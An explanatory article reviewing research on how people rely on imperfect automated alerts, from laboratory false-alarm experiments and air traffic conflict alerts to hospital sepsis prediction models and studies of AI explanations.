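Students whose aid was prone to false alarms did unexpectedly badly at the joystick task. Dixon and his colleagues measured tracking error in the first few seconds of each trial, before any fault or alert. It averaged 243 for these students, although silence from their aid always meant that nothing was wrong. It averaged 182 for students whose aid was prone to misses, who had good reason to watch the gauge, and between 98 and 131 in the other two groups. The researchers concluded that false alarms had reduced reliance as well as compliance, and that they did more harm overall than misses. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues' *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic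 Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* had reported similar evidence from an earlier experiment, in which eye tracking showed that frequent false alarms drew pilots' gaze towards the gauges and away from other work.

These students may not have stopped trusting the aid when it was silent. The aid prone to false alarms gave an alert in 72 of the 80 trials, so a student who looked at the gauge early may have been preparing for an alert that was almost certain to come. Dixon and colleagues considered this explanation but thought the students' slow responses counted against it. The other faulty aid gave only eight alerts, so the experiment also cannot separate the effect of false alerts from the effect of frequent alerts. With about eight students in each group, the difference in tracking error between the two faulty aids was not statistically significant.

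Related experiments have produced conflicting results on how false alarms affect a person's other work. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots did a tracking task while a display warned them of nearby aircraft. As false alerts became more common, the pilots complied less and their tracking improved, presumably because they were ignoring the interruptions. In Colcombe's dissertation, written under Wickens's guidance, higher false alarm rates made tracking worse. Ignoring alerts may free attention that checking them would take up, and small details of the task could determine which people do.

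The finding that false alarms are worse than misses also depends on how the researchers scored the errors. They gave the two tasks equal priority and put a fault in half the trials. In a power station, faults are much rarer, and missing one may do far more harm than a second's delay.

### Is 70% reliability enough?

Taken together, the two faulty aids left students worse off than having no aid. In *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation*, Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined earlier experiments to estimate how reliable an aid must be to avoid this. They put the break-even point at about 70%, below which an aid may be worse than none, but this threshold is uncertain.

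Reliability here means the share of all cases that the aid judges correctly, including those in which it correctly gives no alert. When the base rate is low, reliability is a poor guide to whether an alert is true. The imaginary network's detector was 99% reliable, but only about 1% of its alerts were true. The 70% figure therefore doesn't apply to the share of alerts that are true, and anyone who used it that way would reject nearly every intrusion detector in use.

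The break-even point should also depend on how well people do without help. An aid that is right 70% of the time could help a person who is right 60% of the time, but it would be less useful to someone who is right 80% of the time alone.

Whether an unreliable alert is considered helpful can also depend on whether speed or accuracy matters more. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver*, describe an earlier experiment with videos of road hazards in which a visual cue pointed to the correct place only half the time. The cue still helped people locate hazards faster, but their accuracy dropped drastically when it pointed to the wrong place. Song and Wolfe also cite driving-simulator studies in which warnings with a false alarm rate above 20% made drivers brake sooner than no warning did.

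### Answering one alert in five

The cry-wolf effect makes people respond to alerts more slowly and also answer fewer of them. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) reported in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* that people tend to match their response rate to the share of alerts that are true. Layman and Roden (2023) write in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* that when experimenters told operators a system was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, the operators complied with its alerts at roughly those rates.

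Matching the response rate to the share of true alerts is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell true alerts from false ones, although it sounds like calibrated trust. Suppose that 20 of 100 alerts are true. A person who answers 20 at random will, on average, catch 20 × 0.2 = 4 of the true ones, respond to 16 false alarms and miss the other 16 true alerts.

| Alerts answered at random | True alerts caught | Wasted responses | Alerts handled correctly |
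|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| 20 | 4 | 16 | 68 |
| 100 | 20 | 80 | 20 |

The last column counts true alerts answered and false ones left alone. By that count it is best to answer nothing, which shows why a count of correct decisions is a bad way to judge people who watch for rare dangers. A better calculation gives each true alert caught a value *v* and each response a cost *c*:

expected gain from answering *n* alerts = *n* × (0.2 × *v* − *c*)

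The average gain per response is the same for every alert. If it is positive, the person should answer all 100 alerts, and if it is negative, none. For example, suppose 20% of alerts are true, a response takes 10 minutes, and catching a true alert saves two hours of repairs. Each response then gains 24 − 10 = 14 minutes on average. Answering every alert gains 1,400 minutes, while matching, which means answering only 20, gains 280.

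A person who has some idea which alerts are true could catch far more than four by answering the 20 most suspicious. People may also match partly to keep learning, because someone who never answers an alert would not find out that the system had improved.

People do not always match their response rate to how often alerts are correct. Layman and Roden cite experiments in which operators who could not check an alert tended to answer all of them or none, a sound strategy if they choose the right extreme. People may also answer nearly all alerts when checking takes little effort. Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton (2014), in *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, had 60 students operate a simulated drill while an alert told them when a cart in a hidden window was full. The four groups had alerts with different rates of false alarms and misses, but all four answered about 97% of their alerts.

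Checking the cart after an alert was sensible. Students earned three points for each second of drilling and 100 for sending off a full cart. If a check took two seconds, they gave up six points, so checking was worthwhile whenever more than about 6% of alerts were true, and most were. Without an alert, students checked the cart about equally often, however many full carts the system missed. Nobody told them about the misses, so they had little chance to learn from them.

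### Fifty impossible journeys

In their own experiment, Layman and Roden asked 52 volunteers, mainly from a university's computing community, to act as junior security analysts. Each alert reported that one user had logged in from two cities too far apart for the time between the logins, such as Seattle and Moscow within two hours. A stolen password could explain that, but so could a mobile connection or a VPN, which routes a person's traffic through another place. Participants had a guide to normal travel times and warning signs. They decided whether to pass each alert to a senior analyst but did not learn whether they were right.

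One group judged 25 true and 25 false alerts. The other judged 7 true and 43 false alerts, so 86% of its alerts were false. The researchers analysed results from 51 people.

| | Half the alerts false | 86% of alerts false |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts passed on (median) | 83% | 86% |
| Share of passed-on alerts that were true (median) | 80% | 33% |
| Time for all the alerts (median) | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |
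| Decisions that were correct (mean) | 75% | 76% |

Layman and Roden conclude that a lower false alarm rate would substantially improve analysts' accuracy, because the alerts passed on by the group with fewer false alarms were much more likely to be true. But that difference would have appeared even if both groups had been equally skilled. In the group with equal numbers of true and false alerts, participants passed on roughly 80% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. At the same rates, the other group would have passed on 5.6 of its 7 true alerts and 8.6 of its 43 false ones, so about 39% of the alerts it passed on would have been true. The actual median was 33% and the mean 42%. The extra false alarms lowered the share of true alerts reaching the senior analyst, but there is little sign that they impaired the juniors' judgement.

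The extra time is harder to dismiss, since both groups judged the same number of alerts. Layman and Roden suggest that participants who saw few true alerts were slower to learn what one looked like, but these false alerts may simply have taken longer to judge than the true ones.

The experiment did not find a cry-wolf effect, in which false alarms lead people to miss more true alerts, but it was not a strong test for one. Each participant saw only seven true alerts, so missing one more lowered the share they passed on by 14 percentage points. On average, participants passed on 69% of true alerts in the group with more false alarms, against 78% in the other group, although the difference could be chance. The session lasted under an hour, too short for anyone to tire of alerts as a working analyst might. Layman and Roden also point to an experiment with phishing emails in which people became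 worse at spotting the malicious ones, but only when 99% of the emails were harmless.

### Conflict alerts at work

Air traffic controllers receive alerts over years, rather than over an hour as in the laboratory experiments. Their radar software projects the paths of aircraft a short way ahead and raises a conflict alert when two aircraft seem about to come closer than the rules allow. Some of these alerts are false because one of the aircraft was already about to turn or level off.

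For *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined the radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts at five American facilities. They worked out whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft changed course in response, how long that took, and whether the aircraft came too close. They found that 47% of the alerts were false. Unlike the students in Dixon's experiment, controllers at the facilities with more false alerts did not ignore more true ones or respond later, and their aircraft did not come too close more often. Controllers had often acted before the alert appeared.

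An earlier report for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, had found the same habit. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, compared 607 conflict alerts with recordings of what controllers said to pilots. Controllers did not respond to 62% of the alerts in en-route centres, which handle aircraft between airports, and 44% of those near airports. None of the unanswered alerts led to an operational error, the FAA's term for letting aircraft get too close. When controllers did respond, they did so before the alert in 67% of cases.

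The two studies may not be independent, since both covered five en-route centres and Wickens commented on the FAA's analysis. They also count useless alerts differently. Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate that 81–87% of conflict alerts were nuisances, meaning that they met the software's criteria but told the controller nothing useful. An alert can be true by Wickens's definition and still be a nuisance if the controller has already turned one of the aircraft. Adding the alerts that controllers had already dealt with to those they never answered gives the 81–87% range. For en-route centres, that is the 62% unanswered plus two thirds of the remaining 38%, or about 87%. A year later, *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) gave the share as 62%, which matches the unanswered alerts alone.

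*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 conflict alerts from a system covering upper airspace in West Africa over 11 months. Experts judged 313 of them (99.4%) to be false. These false alerts occurred partly because the system combined position data from different sensors badly. Controllers saw about one alert a day, but only two true ones in the whole period. The researchers surveyed 26 controllers about how the false alerts affected them, but two true alerts were too few to measure whether controllers had become slower to respond to real conflicts.

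### Do controllers simply see the traffic?

The obvious explanation for the missing cry-wolf effect is that controllers watch the aircraft on radar all day and notice most conflicts without the software. When an alert appears, they can judge it at a glance. In the laboratory, students had to read a difficult gauge while steering with a joystick, and every check took time from something else. The FAA's timing data support this explanation. About a third of the alerts also disappeared almost at once, because the controller had already resolved the conflict or it had resolved without action, which fits the same explanation.

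But controllers who ignored the alerts altogether would have produced much the same data. They would have turned aircraft when the radar picture showed a need to, however many false alerts their facility had. So the absence of a cry-wolf effect does not show that these controllers trusted the alerts, or even used them.

The alerts matter most when a controller has overlooked a conflict. According to the FAA's figures, controllers acted after the alert in only about 13–19% of cases, and some of them would have acted without it. If false alarms made controllers slower in the few cases where they depended on the alert, an average over all true alerts could easily hide the delay. A comparison of five facilities is also a weak test, because facilities differ in traffic, staffing and airspace as well as in false alerts.

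FAA rules also require controllers to evaluate every conflict alert without delay and take appropriate action, so a controller may check an alert promptly even when expecting it to be false. The students had no such duty. Controllers may also tolerate many false alerts because they can see why the software raised them. A warning about two aircraft that really were converging until one levelled off is easier to take seriously than a warning about an aircraft that doesn't exist.

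At least 44% of the 607 alerts, or about 267, went unanswered. None of these ended in an error, but with a sample of that size the true error rate could still be as high as about 1 in 90, at 95% confidence. The FAA had commissioned the report after several incidents outside the sample in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly to alerts. Allendoerfer and colleagues also warned that so many nuisance alerts could make controllers less responsive to genuine ones.

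Being able to see the traffic probably protects controllers from the cry-wolf effect, but not every job with alerts offers that protection. A security analyst has no constant view of the network comparable to a radar screen, and usually has to search for the evidence after the alert arrives. In that respect, the analyst is closer to the students than to the controllers.

### Alerts that admit doubt

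Software can soften the trade-off between false alarms and misses by showing how likely each alert is to be right. Sorkin and colleagues proposed this in 1988 and called such alerts likelihood alarms. A likelihood alarm uses the same scores as an ordinary alarm but sorts them into grades, with several thresholds instead of one. It detects nothing new, but it shows more of what the software has computed, so a busy person can go to the likeliest cases first.

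Allendoerfer and colleagues also recommended graded alerts for controllers, but these alerts would become more conspicuous as a conflict became more urgent. Urgency differs from likelihood, since a controller can be certain that two aircraft are on a collision course and still have ten minutes to act.

*Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) compared ordinary and graded alarms in a simulated subway security check. Graduate students searched X-ray images of bags for knives, guns and scissors, aided by software that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. The ordinary alarm displayed either "Danger" or "Safe". The graded alarm could also display "Warning" or "Possible safe". At 80% reliability, Zhou's settings gave the following results for every 100 bags, 30 of which held a forbidden item.

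| Alarm | Message | Bags with an item | Bags without | Share with an item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Danger | 24 | 14 | 63% |
| Ordinary | Safe | 6 | 56 | 10% |
| Graded | Danger | 17 | 5 | 77% |
| Graded | Warning | 7 | 9 | 44% |
| Graded | Possible safe | 4 | 16 | 20% |
| Graded | Safe | 2 | 40 | 5% |

"Danger" was therefore stronger evidence in the graded system than in the ordinary one, but Zhou describes the word as carrying the same information in both. Each participant used both systems, so a person who learned what the word meant from one would have misjudged it in the other.

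Zhou measured performance with *d′* (pronounced "d prime"), a standard score for how well someone tells targets from everything else:

*d′* = *z*(share of targets reported) − *z*(share of harmless items reported)

Here *z* converts a share into its position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. Guessing scores zero. Someone who makes both kinds of error at the same rate scores about 1.05 when right 70% of the time, 1.68 at 80% and 2.56 at 90%. Because most bags are safe, a person could get a high percentage of correct answers by calling every bag safe, but that wouldn't raise this score.

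With the ordinary alarm, participants did better as the software improved. With the graded alarm, they did best at 80% reliability and worst at 90%, where their average of 1.87 was well below the 2.56 that the software would have scored alone. The difference between the two alarms was statistically significant only at 90%, so the graded alarm's advantage at 80% could have been due to chance.

Zhou's explanation is that finer grades add little when a system is nearly always right, while the vague messages cause confusion. But that confusion cannot explain the whole drop. At 90% reliability, only 16 bags in 100 received a "Warning" or "Possible safe". A participant who followed the clear messages and guessed at random on those 16 would have scored about 2.4. Those who averaged 1.87 must also have overruled many of the clear messages, or done badly for some unrelated reason.

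An unrelated reason is quite possible, because each reliability level had only six participants. Zhou also excluded one recruit for doing worse than the software, reasoning that he had misunderstood or ignored the instructions. Yet the remaining participants also did worse than the software, on average, when they used the graded alarm at 90% reliability. The recommendation to use graded alarms for less reliable systems and simple ones for very reliable systems is plausible, but this experiment is too small to support it firmly. Colcombe's dissertation gives another reason for caution, because graded alerts did not make up for the harm done by a threshold that produced many false alarms.

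The experiment also included a mode that hid every bag the software called safe. Participants in the 70% group found this unacceptable, as it would have let nine of every 30 forbidden items through. Participants in the 90% group gave it the highest trust ratings of the three modes, although it would still have let three of every 30 through.

### When the software is the better judge

People often do worse with a good aid than they would by simply following it. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, tested whether this happens because people overestimate themselves or underestimate the aid. In a simulated quality-control task, 80 students in Tel Aviv judged whether products were faulty from the length of vertical bars in pictures, first alone and then with an aid that recommended "Sort out" or "Pass". One group used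 an aid that was better at the task than the students, and the other used an aid that was worse than the students. Half of each group learned after every decision whether they had been right.

The percentages below convert *d′* on the assumption that both kinds of error were equally common.

| Who decided | *d′* | Roughly equivalent share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Students alone | 1.8 | 81% |
| Weaker aid alone | 1.05 | 70% |
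| Students with the weaker aid, with or without feedback | 1.6 | 79% |
| Better aid alone | 2.6 | 90% |
| Students with the better aid, no feedback | 2.0 | 84% |
| Students with the better aid and feedback | 2.5 | 89% |

Without feedback, students with the better aid did not do significantly better than students had done alone. They followed some of its advice but overruled it too often. Students with the weaker aid followed it too often and did worse than they had alone. The weaker aid was right 70% of the time, which is Wickens and Dixon's supposed break-even point, but the students were already right 81% of the time without it.

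Overconfidence does not explain this pattern well. Students who were more confident in their own decisions did not follow the aid any less, and those with the weaker aid took its advice even though they trusted it less than themselves. On a five-point scale, students rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 3.5 and their trust in the better aid at about 3.4, although the aid was clearly more accurate, which could reflect either overconfidence or undertrust. Students who trusted the aid more also relied on it more, in Meyer's sense of accepting its "Pass" (a modest correlation of 0.31), but they did not comply with it more.

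Wiczorek and Meyer suggest instead that people treat the aid as a teammate, feeling that they should contribute something themselves but also take some notice of a helper assigned to them. The researchers cite similar behaviour between people. In one experiment on advice, experts accepted about 20% of what novices told them, while novices accepted no more than 40% of what more knowledgeable people told them. The explanation fits both errors, but Wiczorek and Meyer thought of it after seeing the results and did not test it.

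Teamwork between a person and an automated system is a good strategy when they have different information. A security analyst who knows that developers are testing a program today can correct software that lacks this information, even if the software is right more often overall. If both judge the same evidence, Wiczorek and Meyer recommend giving the decision to whichever is better at it. Otherwise, they suggest telling people how the two compare and training them to recognise cases that are difficult for the system. A likelihood alarm could help by marking those cases.

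Feedback led students with the better aid to follow its advice more often, so they performed almost as well as the aid itself, but their trust ratings did not rise. Feedback did not help students with the weaker aid, who kept taking bad advice even when they could see the results.

All the students received feedback on 80 practice decisions with their aid, but those whose feedback then stopped used the better aid poorly. A short training course might therefore have little lasting effect. Students who kept receiving feedback were told the answer immediately, 200 times in a row, whereas people in many workplaces get only a later summary of their performance, if anything. The students' improvement is therefore probably close to the most that feedback can achieve.

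## Sepsis alerts: trusting a warning whose rule is hidden

Doctors may never find out for certain whether a sepsis alert was right, whereas students in a laboratory can learn at once whether they judged an item correctly. Sepsis is an abnormal reaction to infection that can make a patient's organs fail. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) calls it the leading cause of death among hospital patients in the United States. Treatment has to start early. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour's delay to a 4% rise in mortality.

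Sepsis is hard to diagnose because a fever or a racing pulse has many other causes, and there is no standard way to diagnose it. When experts from across the United States reviewed the same cases, they often disagreed about which patients had sepsis. Because hospitals already store temperatures, pulse rates and blood results electronically, many use software that searches these records for signs of sepsis. The doctors and nurses who receive its alerts often can't see the rule that triggers them.

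### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems sells software for patient records. In 2018 it released a sepsis model based on more than 400,000 patient visits to three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model gives each patient a new score every 15 minutes, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. The model was fairly simple and added up weighted facts about the patient, so its rule was hidden mainly because Epic owned it, not because it was too complex to read.

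*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model, which hundreds of hospitals were already using, on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays (7%). The model's AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, was 0.63. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported a substantially better result.

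With alerts set to start at a score of 6, the published totals give these outcomes:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of sepsis cases while flagging 18% of all stays. About 12% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 6.6% of all patients, so an alert was a modest reason to check the patient. The absence of an alert was much less informative. It lowered the chance of sepsis only from 6.6% to 5.4%, so a nurse who relied on it would have been relying mostly on the fact that few patients have sepsis.

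Epic disputed the findings. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning a hospital should do first. It also said customers had "complete transparency" into the model.

A different threshold would not have helped much, though the point about tuning is reasonable. The AUC covers every possible threshold, and a higher threshold would have missed more than 67% of cases. A nurse who sees only a score gains little from the model details that Epic shares with the hospital as a customer.

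Both sides also supported their case with the 183 stays in which the model flagged a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. The researchers presented this as a poor return, one such patient for every 38 flagged, while Epic presented it as 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. The fairer description depends on how long each check takes and how many of the 183 would have done better with earlier treatment, and the study did not measure either.

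Part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. Results from later tests elsewhere also varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports published AUCs for this first version ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

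### The second version

The first version of Epic's sepsis model counted antibiotics among its signs of sepsis. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so some alerts gave them no new information. In 2022 Epic released a second version that addressed this problem. Hospitals can adjust it using data from their own past patients, but it combines many small decision trees, which makes it harder to understand than the first.

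In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 visits to four US health systems. To compare the sites fairly, they set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases it could assess.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
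| Score needed for an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Typical warning time before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The last row covers patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against using the model's scores for them. Including those cases lowers the share of sepsis cases the model caught at Michigan from 60% to about 42%.

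The second version was still clearly better than the first, which had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. This comparison is fairer than one with the 0.63 from 2021, because the new study included many emergency patients who soon went home, and they are easier to tell from people with sepsis. Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.89 across 198,494 visits to hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system, but only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department.

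Nobody treating those patients saw the scores, so the alerts could not have influenced the results. In the four-site study, an alert might prompt a doctor to order blood cultures and antibiotics, both of which help a case meet the study's definition of sepsis. This could make the model seem more accurate. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk but found no significant change in the sepsis rate after the new version went live.

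Dutta and colleagues also checked whether the model's scores only reflected what doctors already suspected. Ignoring every score after an order for antibiotics or blood cultures did not lower the AUC, but ignoring every score after the first order for lactate, a blood test often used when sepsis is suspected, lowered it from 0.89 to 0.75. So the model seems to recognise sepsis before treatment starts, though less well than the AUC of 0.89 suggests.

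In the same study, the definition of sepsis most common in research gave 5,832 cases, while the one used for reporting hospital quality gave 2,366. An alert for the same patient could therefore be true under one definition and false under the other.

As of August 2025, Epic said that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version and that more than 100 organisations still used the first. Wong and colleagues did not test whether either version saves lives.

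### How nurses came to trust Sepsis Watch

Duke University Hospital built its own system, Sepsis Watch, around a deep learning model that nobody could read as a set of rules. The developers, including Sendak, gave low priority to explaining the model. They doubted that an explanation would mean much when doctors do not fully understand what causes sepsis or agree on what it is. Instead, they documented the model thoroughly and tested it on Duke's own patients.

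The hospital's sepsis alerts reach doctors through a nurse. A model estimates each emergency patient's risk of developing sepsis within four hours and displays it as a coloured card on a tablet. The nurse, a member of the hospital's rapid response team, watches the cards, checks the records of high-risk patients and phones the doctor in charge. If the doctor agrees that sepsis is likely, the nurse follows the patient's treatment. Before the launch, staff saw figures on the model's overall accuracy and examples of patients whose sepsis it would have detected hours before the diagnosis.

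Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of these nurses and seven emergency doctors. The nurses spoke well of the model's accuracy and said their trust had grown as they saw its predictions come true. They did not know how it worked, and they couldn't answer the doctors who sometimes asked why a patient had a high score.

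The doctors trusted Sepsis Watch less. One recalled at least two patients who went to intensive care without a call from the system. Another said that ordering blood cultures always brought a call an hour later, which added nothing because the doctor had already thought of infection. Some wanted to know how the model reached its predictions, and several asked for feedback on cases they had missed and the model had caught.

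The nurses and doctors may have seen different parts of the system's record. Some of the nurses also worked in intensive care, where patients flagged by the model later arrived seriously ill, and the project team gave them figures on its successes. The doctors noticed the interruptions, the false alarms and the patients it missed. Both groups could have drawn sensible conclusions from unrepresentative samples. Three of the nurses and one of the doctors had helped to develop the programme, which may have made the nurses' accounts more favourable.

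Trust was not the only thing that affected behaviour. Doctors said they were more likely to ignore an automatic pop-up than a telephone call. Some watched the patient more closely or ordered tests sooner even when they doubted a prediction. The nurses sometimes waited for more information before calling, which used up some of the time gained by the early warning.

### TREWS and the clinicians who answered it

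Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed another system, TREWS (Targeted Real-time Early Warning System), which sends alerts directly to the people treating the patient. A doctor can confirm that the patient has sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it until more information arrives. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, report results from five hospitals over two years:

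- The system screened 469,419 visits and raised 31,591 alerts.
- Clinicians had entered an evaluation for 73% of the alerts within three hours, and eventually did so for 89%. Most comparable systems get a response to between 6% and 45%.
- They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated.
- The system detected 82% of sepsis cases.

Clinicians clearly took the alerts seriously, but they left about six in ten of those they evaluated unconfirmed. The figures do not show how often they were right to leave an alert unconfirmed. A confirmed alert is also weaker evidence than an independent diagnosis, because the alert may have persuaded the doctor.

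*Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (Adams et al., 2022) covers 6,877 patients with sepsis whose alerts came before they received any antibiotics. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower where a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than where nobody did.

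This result is encouraging, but the study was not a randomised trial. Every patient in the comparison had an alert, so it shows which outcomes accompanied a quick response to TREWS, not what would have happened without it. A patient with obvious sepsis may get a quick confirmation and also be easier to treat. A well-staffed ward may answer alerts faster and give better care in general. Statistical adjustment can remove such differences only if the researchers measured them.

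Henry and her colleagues also interviewed 13 doctors and seven nurses at one of the hospitals. None fully understood the model, and some wrongly believed it checked readings against fixed limits, as the hospital's previous alert had done. The alert page marked the most important readings with a star, but the staff had little time to study such details. They trusted the system because they had watched it work with different patients, heard colleagues recommend it, or read about how it was tested. One doctor wanted to know whether the patients in those tests resembled the doctor's own.

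At the staff's request, TREWS also waited for a sign of organ trouble before raising an alert. Doctors could then examine the patient and find something wrong, which probably made the alerts easier to believe. But waiting delayed some warnings.

### Can a hidden rule deserve trust?

These clinicians trusted systems they could not explain. Someone might object that they should not have:

1. A clinician should trust an alert only with good reason to think it is right about this patient.
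2. To have such a reason, the clinician must know why the software raised the alert.
3. If the rule is hidden, the clinician does not know why.
4. So an alert from a hidden rule does not deserve trust.

The third premise is true by definition, and the first is hard to reject when a wrong decision could kill someone. The usual reply is to deny the second. The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors were right to prescribe aspirin for some 70 years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, because they had seen it work. Sendak and colleagues compare their model to a laboratory test. Most doctors know how often a blood test is right but could not explain how the laboratory's machine produces the result.

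The reply, if correct, shows that a good record can justify trust in a hidden rule, not that every hidden rule deserves trust. Drugs go through trials before doctors prescribe them, and regulators check laboratory tests, but Epic's first model reached hundreds of hospitals before outsiders had properly tested it. By the reply's own standard, those hospitals had little reason to trust it.

Even a good record may not apply to the patient in front of the doctor, for example because the alert is now being used on different patients. To catch 60% of cases, Epic's second version needed a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. Michigan would have caught fewer cases with Emory's threshold, and nobody could have told from an individual score. The same can happen within one hospital if it opens a transplant ward or a laboratory changes how it measures something. A doctor who knew the rule could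 ask whether the signs it uses still mean the same thing.

A model's record also provides little evidence about rare cases. Suppose a hospital has had only ten patients with an unusual form of sepsis, and the model caught eight. Its true detection rate for such patients could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. Thousands of ordinary cases would narrow that range only if the unusual ones resembled them, which is hard to judge without knowing what the model looks for.

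The reply is weakest where nobody learns the outcome. If a doctor gives antibiotics after an alert and the patient recovers, the alert may have saved a life or led to unnecessary treatment. If neither the software nor the doctor suspects sepsis, the patient may never have the tests and treatment that the research definition requires, in which case the record would not show sepsis or a missed case.

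The second premise is therefore too strong, but a weaker version holds. A clinician doesn't need to know why the software raised an alert, but does need some reason to think this patient is like those on whom the software did well. A recent test in the same hospital provides that reason for most patients. For an unusual patient, the clinician has to examine them or find out more about the rule.

### Do explanations help?

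One way to try to reveal a hidden rule is to show which information mattered most to a prediction. If this worked well, a clinician could notice when the software was using the wrong evidence and overrule its prediction.

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomised study of 457 hospital clinicians in the United States. Each clinician read descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure and judged whether they had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some cases came with predictions from a model of normal accuracy, and others with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw an explanation, in which the software highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that had supposedly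 led to the prediction.

On their own, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows how the models changed that.

| Model | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations for the biased model highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have alerted clinicians to the bias. Yet clinicians who saw the explanations did only about two points better than those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance. The biased model hurt clinicians' performance far more than the normal model helped it.

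These were written cases in an online survey, so the clinicians could not examine a patient or learn over several weeks that the model was unreliable. The study also tested only one kind of explanation, a highlighted X-ray, which shows where the software found its evidence but leaves the clinician to work out what it found and whether it matters. An explanation in words might help clinicians more, or it might only be more persuasive.

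Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024), in *Care to Explain?*, compared two kinds of explanation with 220 doctors who read chest X-rays using simulated AI advice. When the advice was correct, doctors did better with explanations that pointed to a place on the image than with ones that compared the image to typical cases. When the advice was wrong, neither kind did much to prevent mistakes.

In a 2026 review, Rehman reports that explanations help mainly when they let people check the answer, but can otherwise raise confidence without improving accuracy. That fits the hospital studies. A nurse can measure blood pressure again if an alert says it is falling, but a star beside "age" gives her nothing to measure. In Rehman's own survey, trust was more closely linked to how accurate people thought a system was than to how well they felt they understood it, although the survey could not show which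 caused which.

### Signallers who understood their automation

*Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018) seems to point the other way. The researchers observed 21 experienced railway signallers at four British control centres who worked with software that sets train routes. The software doesn't show which route it will choose next, so signallers have to anticipate it and step in if they expect a bad choice. A researcher recorded what each signaller was doing every five seconds for 90 minutes, and the signallers then rated 19 statements about the software.

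Signallers who intervened least were more likely than those who intervened most to say that they trusted the software, understood how it worked and understood why it made its decisions. Only one of the six statements about reliability and competence distinguished the two groups. Balfe and her colleagues conclude that understanding may matter more in real workplaces than in laboratories, where reliability has usually mattered most.

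The evidence for this is thin. The main comparison was between eight signallers and five. The researchers compared 19 statements across three kinds of activity and found nine apparent differences, where chance alone would produce about three. One signaller, observed twice at the same desk on days without problems, intervened far more on one day than on the other. Since everyone used the same software, its reliability may have varied too little to explain differences between signallers. The direction of cause is also unclear, because signallers who leave the software alone may get more chances to learn how it behaves.

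The signallers also had a different kind of understanding from the one that explanations of medical models are meant to provide. They needed to predict what the software would do in a familiar situation, which people can learn by watching it for years. The staff who used TREWS learned about it in much the same way, though some were wrong about how it calculated risk.

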